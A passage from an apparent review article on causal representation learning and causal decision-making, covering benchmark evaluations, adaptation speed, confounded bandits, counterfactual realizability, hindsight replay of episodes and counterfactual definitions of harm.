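The contrastive method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the tunnel's lamp flickers and its sensors are noisy. This probably explains why the method worked only on simulated data. On the real images, it produced very different graphs across five runs. CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine why.

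The third method extracts the information that two sensors share. It recovered the three colours by comparing the camera with light sensors, but failed to recover a filter's angle by comparing the camera with a sensor that measures that angle almost perfectly. The part of the network that processes images had not learned to extract the angle, although the same architecture could do so when trained with labels.

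Gamella and colleagues set the lamp and filters according to a causal structure they chose. The experiment therefore tests only whether the methods can handle a real camera and real sensors. It also doesn't prove that the methods can't work, since a different network or more data might have helped. But a method meant for general use should arguably succeed on such a simple system.

### Later tests and the problem of scoring

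Later results on realistic simulations are also mixed. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports results for four earlier methods on the falling-object scenes in *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes whose true variables and graphs are known. Their MCC ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, and their R² from 0.42 to 0.60. The method with the lowest MCC had the best graph score, and the one with the highest MCC had the worst. A good graph score therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph's nodes are the right variables.

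*TRACE* (2026) reports a much higher MCC, 0.970, for a method applied to images of a simulated cart balancing a pole. But the test was designed to meet the method's assumptions, and the score covers only the cart's position and the pole's angle, both directly visible in the images.

High scores can also be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that each of the usual measures fails in at least one common situation. The MCC, for instance, can be high just because the true variables are correlated. If two variables have a correlation of 0.8, a representation that stores only their average, twice, has an MCC of about 0.95, although it can't distinguish them.

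### Do causal models adapt faster?

In 2019, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that a model with the correct causal structure should adapt to a change faster than other models. An intervention usually alters one mechanism, so the correct model has to relearn only that mechanism, while a model with the wrong causal arrows may have to relearn several. They therefore proposed inferring an arrow's direction by comparing how fast models with each direction adapt.

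*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) examines the argument in the case where a cause X and an effect Y each have K possible values. One model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), and the other stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both have the same number of parameters and fit the original data equally well. After an intervention, each model updates its parameters slightly with every new case.

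If the intervention changes P(X), the causal model has to adjust K parameters and the reverse model all K² + K. With 20 values, that is 20 against 420. But Le Priol and colleagues point out that the number of parameters doesn't in itself determine the speed of this kind of learning. Their analysis uses the squared distance between the old parameters and the new ones. After T cases, the expected error is at most

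(distance/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where c sets the size of the updates and B limits how strongly one case can affect them. Both are the same for the two models, so the model with less distance to cover has the better guarantee.

When the intervention is on the cause, the reverse model's distance is provably at least K times the causal model's. The parameters are log probabilities, and by Bayes' rule, a change in log P(x) appears in log P(x | y) for each of the K values of y. The reverse model therefore needs the same correction K times, as well as an update to P(Y).

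When the intervention is on the effect, either model can have the advantage. The earlier example, in which X and Y agree 80% of the time and X causes Y, illustrates both cases. The squared distances are:

| Intervention | Causal model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| X is now 1 in 80% of cases | 0.96 | 2.21 |
| Y is now 1 in 80% of cases, whatever X is | 3.84 | 2.88 |

In the second case, X and Y become independent. The causal model already gives Y = 1 a probability of 80% when X is 1, so only its probability for X = 0 has to change, from 20% to 80%. The reverse model needs three smaller changes: P(Y=1) rises from 50% to 80%, P(X=1 | Y=1) falls from 80% to 50%, and P(X=1 | Y=0) rises from 20% to 50%. Each of these adds 0.96 to the reverse model's distance. The causal model's single change is twice as large as each of them on the logarithmic scale, so after squaring it adds four times as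 much as each.

Le Priol and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 20 values. When they drew the original probabilities uniformly, the causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster on average when both kinds of intervention were equally common. When they drew the probabilities differently, the causal model was only slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after interventions on the effect.

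These differences must come from the direction of the arrow, because the two models had the same data, size and starting accuracy. But both models were given X and Y, so the experiment doesn't involve learning a representation. The causal model also only adapts faster, since the reverse model fits the changed environment equally well with enough new cases. And if most interventions act directly on the effect, the test that Bengio and colleagues proposed could give the wrong causal direction.

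### Robots and added modules

Testing whether causal representations improve transfer in agents requires environments whose mechanisms researchers can change. In 2020, Ossama Ahmed and colleagues released CausalWorld, a benchmark that lets researchers do this with simulated robots that manipulate blocks. Such a benchmark makes controlled tests possible, but researchers still can't attribute a gain to causal structure if the agents also differ in other ways that could explain it.

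Cheng and colleagues built their idea into Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model that generates video and robot actions. They added a module that selects a few image regions and passes them to the part that generates actions. Average success on 17 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 24% to 43%, with improvements on 13. The original model had the same further training on the same demonstrations, so extra data can't explain the gain.

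The added module itself could explain the improvement, since Cheng and colleagues did not test it without the penalty that makes it selective. The robot also kept its ordinary connection from image to action, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. In a test on the four best tasks, success fell from 71% to 60% when the robot could use only the regions the module selected, and to 25% when it could use only the same number of random regions. The module evidently selects useful regions, but any good attention mechanism would do the same.

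Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Zeva*, let a robot store a record of each action and the visible change that followed, and consult these records when it acts again. They call this "in-context causal learning". In one simulated test, cumulative success rose from 26% on the first attempt to 73% within four. But four independent attempts with a 26% chance each would already succeed at least once about 70% of the time. (The figure would be lower if some tasks are much harder than others.)

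Better evidence comes from five tasks with a real robot, where average success was 78% with the memory and 42% without it. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare the memory with an equally large memory of ordinary observations, so the result doesn't show that the improvement came from recording causes and effects.

*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that raised returns by at least 14% over other methods in six simulated control tasks with noisy observations. But the method also includes a new component that removes noise, and it has more parameters than the alternatives. Either difference could account for the gain. The paper defines a "causal state" as a summary of the observations that predicts rewards and next states as well as the full observations do. Such a summary could include a barometer reading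 that predicts a storm, even though the reading doesn't cause the storm.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

*InfluenceField* (2026) describes a model of images and text that represents how objects influence each other, and breaks down its 13.1-point gain over the original model. Adding an ordinary network component of the same size accounts for 4.8 points, and the new architecture for another 2.3. The remaining 6.0 come from training objectives that use the results of interventions, but 1.5 of these are due to the additional data. That leaves 4.5 points, about a third of the gain, that are specific to causal training. This training also made the model's answers more consistent, which the other changes barely did.

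*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) separated the benefit of causal structure from the benefit of knowing the right variables. The agents had to choose actions that would not push a certain variable past a safety limit within three steps. Each agent used a learned model to predict the results of its possible actions and rejected any actions that looked unsafe. The environments had 10 or 20 variables, and each action set one or two of them, but only one during training.

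The causal model had a separate mechanism for each variable and learned which variables influence which. One version used the true variables, which the agent could observe with some noise. Another had to learn its own variables from the same observations. The table gives the rate of unsafe choices on a scale where 0 is a planner with the true model and 1 is a planner that assumes actions have no effect:

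| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, true variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Same, but without a penalty on arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Causal, learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Best such model, told what actions set | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

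All the models had the same training data. When given the true variables, the causal model found the exact graph in every run with 10 variables and was the safest on average. Its lead was clearest for pairs of actions that were not in the training data, which it could handle by combining mechanisms it had learned separately.

With learned variables, the causal model did worse than models with no causal structure. Its training did not ensure that its third variable, for example, matched the environment's third variable, so when the agent simulated setting one variable, it changed something else. Madapathi recovered much of the lost performance by overwriting the affected variables in the model's predictions with the values the action would give them.

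The comparison with the best unstructured models may still overstate the value of the graph, because those models had to encode the observations and the causal model with true variables did not. Comparing the first two rows of the table is cleaner, since they differ only in the pressure to leave out arrows. This pressure reduced unsafe choices in all four columns, but mostly by less than the typical variation between environments. Ghosh found that models with a corrupted graph did worse than models with no graph.

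An earlier version of Madapathi's study reported a 36-fold reduction in unsafe choices. Madapathi withdrew this claim after discovering that, in every run, the causal model had learned a graph with no arrows. The test checked only whether a model knew that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, including values outside the training range. In that version, when the agent set a variable, that variable's mechanism received only the new value as input, so the causal model could learn this rule and pass the test without learning how any variable affects another.

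## Choosing actions by counterfactuals

Madapathi's agents rejected an action if their model predicted that it would push a variable past a safety limit. In most planning, the agent similarly predicts what each available action would do, which is a level 2 question, and picks the one with the best predicted result. Level 3 questions are about what would have happened otherwise, and it isn't obvious how the answers could help an agent that hasn't chosen yet.

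### Why ordinary planning needs only level 2

In a fully observed Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Let V(s) be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Then

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Standard planning algorithms solve this equation, and an action that attains the maximum in each state makes up a best policy. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues likewise say that an agent that already knows the environment's dynamics can find an optimal policy by standard planning. The equation contains only the transition kernel and the rewards, so level 2 knowledge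 about the agent's own actions is sufficient.

Counterfactuals would add information about how the results of different actions are related for the same person. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. A might cure everyone B can cure, or as many as 40% of patients might be curable only by B. A doctor who can give each patient just one drug, and knows nothing else about them, should choose A in both cases, because the expected number of cures depends only on each drug's cure rate.

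*What Capable Agents Must Know* used a version of the two coin models to prove that even an exact kernel doesn't generally determine what another action would have led to. But an agent can do without this knowledge. The two environments in the proof have the same kernel, so every policy earns the same expected reward in both, and an agent loses nothing by not knowing which one it is in.

Deterministic environments are the exception, because there an agent that knows the kernel also has level 3 knowledge. A chess player who knows the rules, for example, can say what the board would have looked like after a different move. But the equation for V(s) does not use these counterfactuals.

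All this assumes that the reward depends only on what actually happens. It doesn't cover objectives such as avoiding harm, which also depend on what would have happened otherwise.

### The greedy casino

The best-known case for choosing actions at level 3 involves an agent that can't see everything relevant. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has found out that gamblers' choice of machine depends on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though the gamblers don't know this. Each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. The machines can sense whether a player is drunk, and the casino has set the chances of winning as follows:

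| Gambler | Lights | Intended machine | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Steady | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The intended machine is the one the gambler would play if nobody interfered. The table implies three different chances of winning:

- Gamblers who play the machine they intended to play win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time.
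- If an inspector assigns the machines at random, M1 pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time and M2 pays (50 + 10 + 20 + 40)/4 = 30%.
- Gamblers who always play the other machine win (50 + 50 + 40 + 40)/4 = 45% of the time.

In the story, the law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. The casino passes a randomised trial, but its customers win half as often as the law requires.

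The 15% is P(Y=1 | X), where X is the machine and Y is 1 for a win. The 30% is P(Y=1 | do(X)). Both figures are the same for M1 and M2, so neither gives any reason to prefer one machine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose choosing by a different quantity:

a\*(x) = argmaxₐ E[Yₐ | X = x]

Here x is the machine the gambler intends to play, and Yₐ is the result if the gambler plays machine a. When a differs from x, the expression combines a natural choice of one machine with the result of playing the other, which makes it a level 3 quantity. In the casino, the rule is to play the machine the gambler does not intend to play. That machine is the better one in every row, so the rule wins 45% of the time, as often as someone who could see both the lights and the gambler's condition would win.

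Applying the rule can also mean following the intention. In the earlier medical example, survival was 25% if everyone got the drug and 40% if nobody did, so based on a trial alone, it would seem best never to use it. But about 44% survive when the doctors choose whom to treat. Of the patients the doctors want to treat, 74% survive with the drug and about 60% would survive without it. Of the others, 32% survive without it and about 5% would survive with it. The best rule for someone who knows only the doctors' intentions is therefore to follow them.

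With two actions, we can calculate the level 3 quantity from data at levels 1 and 2. In the trial, half the people assigned to M1 would have played it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. If q is the chance of winning for the other half, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

so q = 0.45. With three machines, there would be two unknown groups for each machine and still only one equation. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore suggest interrupting people just before they act, recording what they intend to do, and randomising their action separately for each intention.

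They simulated this with three versions of Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that tries each action about as often as it seems likely to be the best one. They also simulated a second casino, where gamblers who choose M1 win 40% of the time and those who choose M2 win 15%, while a trial finds 35% for M1 and 37.5% for M2. Playing the other machine is again best and wins 45%. The table shows the average number of wins lost over 1,000 rounds, compared with a player who sees everything:

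| Algorithm | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intention | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses the intention as an extra input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Uses the intention and past gamblers' results | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The algorithm that ignores the intention loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per round in the greedy casino, or about 150 in total. More rounds wouldn't help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the algorithm's regret grows linearly.

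### Does the rule require level 3?

The casino seems to show that an agent sometimes needs level 3 knowledge to act well. But suppose we record the intention as a variable I before the gambler acts, and call the machine actually played A. If asking about the intention doesn't change anything else, then

E[Yₐ | X = x] = E[Y | do(A = a), I = x]

The right-hand side is a level 2 quantity because it is the effect of an action among people who share a characteristic known beforehand, like the effect of a drug among severe cases.

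A referee made much the same objection in NIPS's published reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, writing that the problem is "just" a contextual bandit if the agent can measure the intention. In a contextual bandit, the agent receives some information before each choice. The authors agreed in their reply that algorithms for contextual bandits can solve the problem if they treat the intention as context. The simulations confirm this, since adding the intention as an ordinary input removed about 93% of the regret in the greedy casino.

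According to the paper, the distinction between an intended and an executed action was new to bandit research and allows an agent to learn from records of ordinary behaviour. Past gamblers played the machines they intended to play, so their results show how often people win when they follow their intentions. The algorithm with the lowest regret used these results and also favoured the machine that looked better early on. The referee asked why the contextual algorithm had not received the same records. The gap between 11.03 and 0.94 therefore doesn't measure the value of counterfactual reasoning alone.

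Using the records doesn't require level 3 either. In the records, the lights and the gambler's condition affect the choice of machine only through the intention. Conditioning on the intention therefore removes the confounding, and P(Y | A = x, I = x) equals P(Y | do(A = x), I = x). The back-door adjustment uses the same reasoning, with severity in place of the intention.

The casino example does prove that an agent can need more than the average effects of its actions. In a second version, the casino swaps the payouts of M1 and M2 in every row. Following the intention now wins 45% of the time and going against it wins 15%, but a randomised trial still finds a 30% win rate for both machines. An agent that knows only the trial's results can't tell the two versions apart, so it can't guarantee a regret below 0.15 per round. To do better in both versions, it has to know which machine is better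 for people with a given intention.

Whether this knowledge belongs to level 2 or level 3 depends on the variables we use to model the environment. In a model with only X and Y, the intention and the action are conflicting values of X, and the knowledge is at level 3. If the model instead has separate variables for the intention (I) and the action (A), along with Y, the knowledge is at level 2. An agent can also learn it by trial and error, without any concept of what would have happened otherwise. The claim that agents need level 3 is therefore true of the smaller model, but an agent with level 2 knowledge and a record of its intentions can have the same competence.

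An intention is useful only if it reflects something the agent can't otherwise observe. If a program computes its first choice entirely from stored inputs, that choice adds no information to them. The rule is more promising for a system that advises or overrules people, since a doctor's first choice may reflect information about a patient that the system doesn't have.

The intention also has to keep the same relation to the hidden causes. A gambler who gets used to playing the other machine may begin to feel drawn to it from the start, and the rule of playing the machine they aren't drawn to would then lead them back to the losing one.

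### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

The casino procedure directly samples quantities such as E[Yₐ | X = x], even when a and x differ, by recording the intention and then overriding it. Researchers used to think that no experiment could do this. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives the usual reason, that nobody can both give the same person a treatment and withhold it.

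Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out the limits of such procedures. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions draws samples from it. An experimenter may pick a new case, measure a variable or randomise a decision. Under suitable conditions, the experimenter may also record the natural decision but change the value that later mechanisms respond to. The main constraint is that each case can go through each causal mechanism only once, so a patient whose body has already responded to a drug can't go back and respond to its absence.

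The joint distribution of a gambler's intended machine and the result of playing a randomly assigned one is realizable, because an experimenter can ask which machine the gambler intends to play, assign one at random and record the result. Each gambler has to play only once.

By contrast, no experiment can directly measure how many of the patients who died untreated would have lived on the drug. The experimenter would have to see a patient die without the drug and then give the same patient the drug, so the mechanism that determines survival would have to run twice.

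Raghavan and Bareinboim prove a general test of which distributions are realizable for an experimenter with the greatest possible powers of this kind. A distribution passes if and only if no variable in the distribution or upstream of it has to take its value under two different conditions. The gambler's case passes because it requires only the natural intention and one result, but the patient's case fails because it requires survival both with and without the drug.

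A realizable distribution can still involve two values of the same cause. Suppose one AI system screens university applications for admission and another screens them for a scholarship, and both can infer an applicant's race only from the name. An experimenter can send the two systems the same application under names that suggest different races. This samples the admission decision for one race together with the scholarship decision for another, and each system decides only once.

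Both experiments can also be described at level 2 by treating two things as separate variables. In the casino, these are the intention and the action. In the university example, they are the names on the two copies, and the experimenter sets both names. Adding variables in this way wouldn't help with the patient who died, because the missing information is how the patient would have responded to a treatment that never took place.

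Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* accordingly divides level 3 into a part that experiments can reach, at least in principle, and a part they can't. The second part includes the share of people who would recover with a treatment but not without it, which differs between the two coin models. Raghavan and Bareinboim's *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026) studies which other counterfactual quantities one can calculate or bound using samples from the first part.

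### Combining intentions with other evidence

An agent may also have other information about a case. In *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim invent a drug court where a judge sends each defendant to counselling or peer support. A treatment succeeds if the defendant doesn't reoffend within three months. The judge succeeds with 25% of low-risk defendants, who make up 80% of the total, and with 75% of high-risk ones. In a randomised trial, counselling succeeds with 60% of each group and peer support with 40%.

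| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Follow the judge | 35% |
| Counselling for everyone | 60% |
| Follow the judge for high-risk defendants, counselling for the rest | 63% |
| Follow the judge for high-risk defendants, do the opposite for the rest | 75% |

The last rule does best because the judge notices something relevant about low-risk defendants but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In simulations, an algorithm that treated the judge's choice as ordinary context took about 200 more rounds to converge than one that also started with the judge's past results. Here, too, the extra causal knowledge sped up learning, but the agent could find the best rule without it.

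Raghavan and Bareinboim also give an example in which an agent can do better than by using its intention alone. Every evening, a woman decides whether to use a social media platform on her computer or her phone, and she wants to stay within a time limit. The company tracks her habits and tries to keep her online. Her chance of staying within the limit depends on whether she is hungry, which she doesn't notice:

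| | Uses the intended device | Uses the other device |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 75% | 65% |
| Not hungry | 55% | 85% |

She is hungry half the time. She succeeds on 65% of evenings if she follows her intentions, 70% if she chooses a device at random, and 75% if she always uses the device she didn't intend to use. She could reach 80% by using the intended device when hungry and the other one when not.

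The platform's advertisements make this possible. If she logs in on her computer, she sees food advertisements when she is hungry and advertisements for a streaming service when she isn't. On her phone it is the other way round. She can therefore note which device she intends to use, log in briefly on either one to see the advertisements, and then decide which to use for the evening.

In a simulation of 2,000 rounds, only the algorithm designed for this strategy got better at picking the right device. An algorithm that used the intention and the advertisement merely as context had much higher regret, and Raghavan and Bareinboim conclude that the strategy is more than a contextual bandit. But it is also an ordinary two-step plan, in which the agent acts to gain information and then acts on what it learns. An agent that knows the effects of both steps, given its intention, needs nothing beyond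 level 2. It does have to remember which device it logged in on, because otherwise it can't learn anything about hunger from the advertisement.

They also prove that no realizable strategy has a higher expected reward than the best strategy of this kind, both in this problem and in all other bandit problems with a certain causal structure. The proof assumes that the agent can set the decision separately for the reward and for the side effect it observes, as the woman does by logging in on one device and spending the evening on another. Park and Lee drop the assumption that all such actions are available. Their method starts from a list of what the agent can manipulate, then uses the causal graph to discard actions that can't be better than the remaining ones.

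### Sequences of decisions

Intentions can also help an agent that makes many decisions in a row. If the hidden influences are new at every step, the agent can treat its current intention i as part of the state and plan with almost the same equation as before:

V(s, i) = maxₐ [R(s, i, a) + γ Σ P(s′, i′ | s, i, do(a)) V(s′, i′)]

The sum now runs over the next state and the next intention, and the equation again contains only level 2 quantities. If the hidden influences persist, as they would for a gambler who stays drunk all evening, earlier intentions and results are also evidence about them. The agent then has to remember those intentions and results and plan as it would in any partly hidden environment.

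Bareinboim and colleagues extend the rule from the casino example to Markov decision processes with confounders. Raghavan and Bareinboim leave extending their own optimality result to sequences of decisions with arbitrary causal graphs for future work, which they call important and non-trivial.

Medical statisticians have developed similar rules for treatment. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) describes "superoptimal" rules, which use the treatment a person would naturally have received as well as the usual medical data. With accurate estimates, such a rule can't do worse than the doctors or the best rule based on the usual data alone, because it can always select the same treatments as either.

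Getting people to reveal their intentions is harder over a long course of treatment. If doctors know that an algorithm will decide, they have little reason to think about what they would have done, so their stated intentions may stop reflecting what they know about the patient. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) adds that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical.

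*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* proposes a solution to the lack of incentive. The doctors make the decisions until the rule finds the best time to depart from them. The rule then takes over, using new medical data but only the intentions recorded before it took over. The doctors therefore never have to state intentions that they know will have no effect, and the rule is still guaranteed to outperform them.

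## Learning from hindsight and goals defined by counterfactuals

An agent whose reward depends only on what actually happens can plan with level 2 knowledge. Counterfactuals might still help it learn more from each past episode. They can also be part of the goal, for instance if the agent is supposed to avoid making people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Replaying a recorded episode

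Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two corridors, exactly one of which is blocked on each trip. The left one is blocked 30% of the time. A sensor reports whether the chosen corridor is blocked, and it is right 90% of the time. The log contains only the robot's choice and the sensor's report.

In one episode, the robot went left and the sensor reported a blockage. To work out whether the robot would have got through on the right, we need a structural causal model and three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

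1. *Abduction.* Use the record to update the probabilities of the background inputs. The probability that the left corridor was blocked rises from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79.
2. *Action.* Replace the robot's choice with "right" and leave everything else as it was.
3. *Prediction.* Run the model with the updated probabilities. The right corridor is open whenever the left one is blocked, so the robot would have got through with probability 0.79.

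After a report of no blockage, the same steps give about 0.05. If the robot always goes left, the sensor reports a blockage in 34% of episodes, so the average answer is 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05, or about 0.3. This is also the level 2 answer, since going right succeeds 30% of the time. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) proved that the average hindsight answer always equals the level 2 answer if the model is correct. An agent with a perfect model therefore doesn't need hindsight to evaluate a policy.

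Hindsight helps when the model is wrong. Suppose the robot believes that the left corridor is blocked half the time. If it simulates new episodes, it will conclude that going right succeeds 50% of the time. If it replays the recorded episodes, it estimates a success probability of 0.9 when a blockage was reported and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.37. This is much closer to the true rate of 0.3, because the real episodes determine how often each report occurs.

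An engineer could also correct the robot's 50% directly from the sensor reports, using only ordinary statistics. The method of Buesing and colleagues is more useful when the hidden conditions are too complicated to model well. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. In their version, the agent saw each tile correctly only about a tenth of the time. A network that generated levels from scratch often produced unsolvable ones, so policies tested on them got misleading scores. A network that inferred the level from a full recorded episode of 50 steps allowed accurate evaluation, even though the recorded moves were random.

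Policies trained on the inferred game levels also did better than policies trained on invented ones. But Buesing and colleagues gave both methods the exact rules of the game and trained the inference network on the true levels, which a real agent may never see. The experiment shows that an agent can use hindsight to make better use of data, but not that learning a good policy requires counterfactual (level 3) knowledge, since the best policy is the same whether an agent finds it through replays or by trying moves in the real game.

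### Coupling the outcomes of different actions

In Sokoban, every move has a certain result, so anyone who knows the level also knows what another move would have done. Medical treatment has uncertain results, and replaying a patient's history then requires a further assumption. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the problem with two actions that can each lead to four states:

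| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the action taken led to state 2. One mechanism that fits the table draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. For the action taken, numbers from 0.25 to 0.5 lead to state 2. For the alternative, the same numbers lead to state 3, so the patient would have ended up there. If the mechanism orders the states 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, those numbers lead to state 4 under the alternative. If state 3 is death and state 4 is recovery, the two mechanisms give opposite answers about this patient, and no experiment can distinguish them.

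The missing information is the coupling, which is how the results of one action match up with the results of another for the same patient. Oberst and Sontag assume "counterfactual stability", which means the result can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. This rules out a change from state 2 to state 3 here, because the probability of state 3 falls while that of state 2 stays the same.

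To get definite probabilities, Oberst and Sontag also assume a mechanism called the Gumbel-max model. Each state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers stay the same when the action changes. In the example, the patient would have stayed in state 2 with probability 0.77 and moved to state 4 with probability 0.23. They find this mechanism plausible in some settings, but acknowledge that data can't confirm it.

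They used it to check a treatment policy for sepsis in a simulated hospital. The policy had been learned from 1,000 patient records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes. Two standard evaluation methods rated it above the simulated doctors, although it was much worse. The average over replayed histories was just as optimistic, because the replays used the same faulty model.

The individual replays were more useful. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one such patient and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it couldn't take glucose into account.

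A wrong coupling would change which patients a reviewer looks at and what the model implies about each, but not the policy's average result, which depends only on the transition probabilities. Level 3 knowledge is therefore needed to know whether a particular patient would have lived, but not to choose the policy with the best average result. Even a rough guess about the coupling may be good enough for finding records worth a doctor's attention.

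### Harm as part of the goal

Counterfactuals have a different role when the goal refers to them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparing each person's outcome with what it would have been under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm(a) = E[max(0, U(default) − U(a))]

If a person's utility U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, harm is the probability that the same person would survive without treatment but die with it. A harm-averse agent maximises expected utility minus λ times harm, where λ is the extra weight it gives to harm.

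In the two coin models, with survival as the outcome, the survival rate is 50% with or without treatment. The treatment changes nobody's outcome in the first model, but in the second it kills everyone who would have lived and saves everyone else. The harm is therefore 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and no experiment can distinguish the two models.

If only survival and harm matter, an agent could avoid the problem by never treating anyone, which is an optimal policy in both models. But suppose the treatment also relieves pain, which is worth 0.1, and the agent subtracts 1 for every death the treatment causes. Treating is then better by 0.1 in the first model and worse by 0.4 in the second. An agent with only level 2 knowledge minimizes its worst-case regret by treating a random fifth of patients, which gives a regret of 0.08 in both models. Low regret therefore requires level 3 knowledge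 for this goal, unlike for choosing a slot machine.

Richens, Beard and Thompson give an example with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment. The first harms nobody, but 10% of all patients given the second die when they would have lived untreated.

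A designer might try to get the same preference without counterfactuals, by giving the agent a larger penalty for deaths after the second treatment. This works until the environment changes. If the first treatment becomes the one that kills and the second becomes harmless, the penalty favours the wrong treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson prove that, for every objective based only on actions and actual outcomes, some change in how outcomes arise will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The theorem assumes that the user cares about outcomes and not just about which action the agent takes. It guarantees that such a change exists but doesn't show how often one would occur in practice.

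They also applied their definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on randomised trial data. Compared with the most effective dose, a slightly lower one reduced harm by 90% and the drug's benefit by only 2%. But this calculation assumes that the random part of a patient's symptoms would be the same at any dose, which is another coupling assumption that the trials can't test.

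### What data reveal about harm

Even without such an assumption, a trial limits how much harm is possible. Write Y₁ for survival with treatment and Y₀ for survival without it. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), Tian and Pearl give bounds that, with the roles of treatment and no treatment swapped, become

max(0, P(Y₀=1) − P(Y₁=1)) ≤ harm ≤ min(P(Y₀=1), P(Y₁=0))

The upper bound holds because everyone the treatment harms would survive without it and die with it. The lower bound holds because if fewer people survive with treatment than without it, the treatment must harm at least enough people to account for the difference. In the two models with 50% survival, the bounds are 0 and 0.5.

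The bounds meet if the outcome of either option is certain. They also meet under monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment affects people in only one direction. Harm then equals the fall in survival if the treatment never saves anyone, and zero if it never kills anyone. But an agent trying to find out whether a treatment is harmful can hardly start by assuming that it never kills anyone.

Records of people who chose their own treatment can narrow the bounds too. Suppose the trial finds 50% survival in both groups, but 90% of people survive when they choose freely. Only 50% would survive if everyone were treated, so at least 40% survive under free choice but would die with treatment. They must have chosen no treatment, so treatment would have harmed them. The probability of harm is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5, which rules out the model in which the treatment does nothing.

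Tian and Pearl apply the same reasoning to an invented lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 1.6% of people died with the drug and 1.4% without it. Among people who chose for themselves, half took the drug. Of those who took it, 0.2% died, compared with 2.8% of those who didn't. Deaths among those who didn't take it make up 1.4% of the whole population, which is also the share who would die if nobody took the drug. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and if the figures are exact, the drug certainly killed the man. Using the trial alone, someone who assumed that the drug never prevents a death would have put the probability that it killed him at only 12.5%.

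Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that measurements of patients' characteristics also help narrow the bounds. Partial knowledge of the causal graph does too, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove exact formulas for the narrowest possible bounds when trials are combined with records of free choices, for any number of treatments and outcomes.

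Information that narrows the bounds can also make harm easier to avoid. In the example with 90% survival, an agent that let people choose would get far better results than one that treated everyone or no one, and it would need only level 2 knowledge to do so.

### Should an agent care what would have happened?

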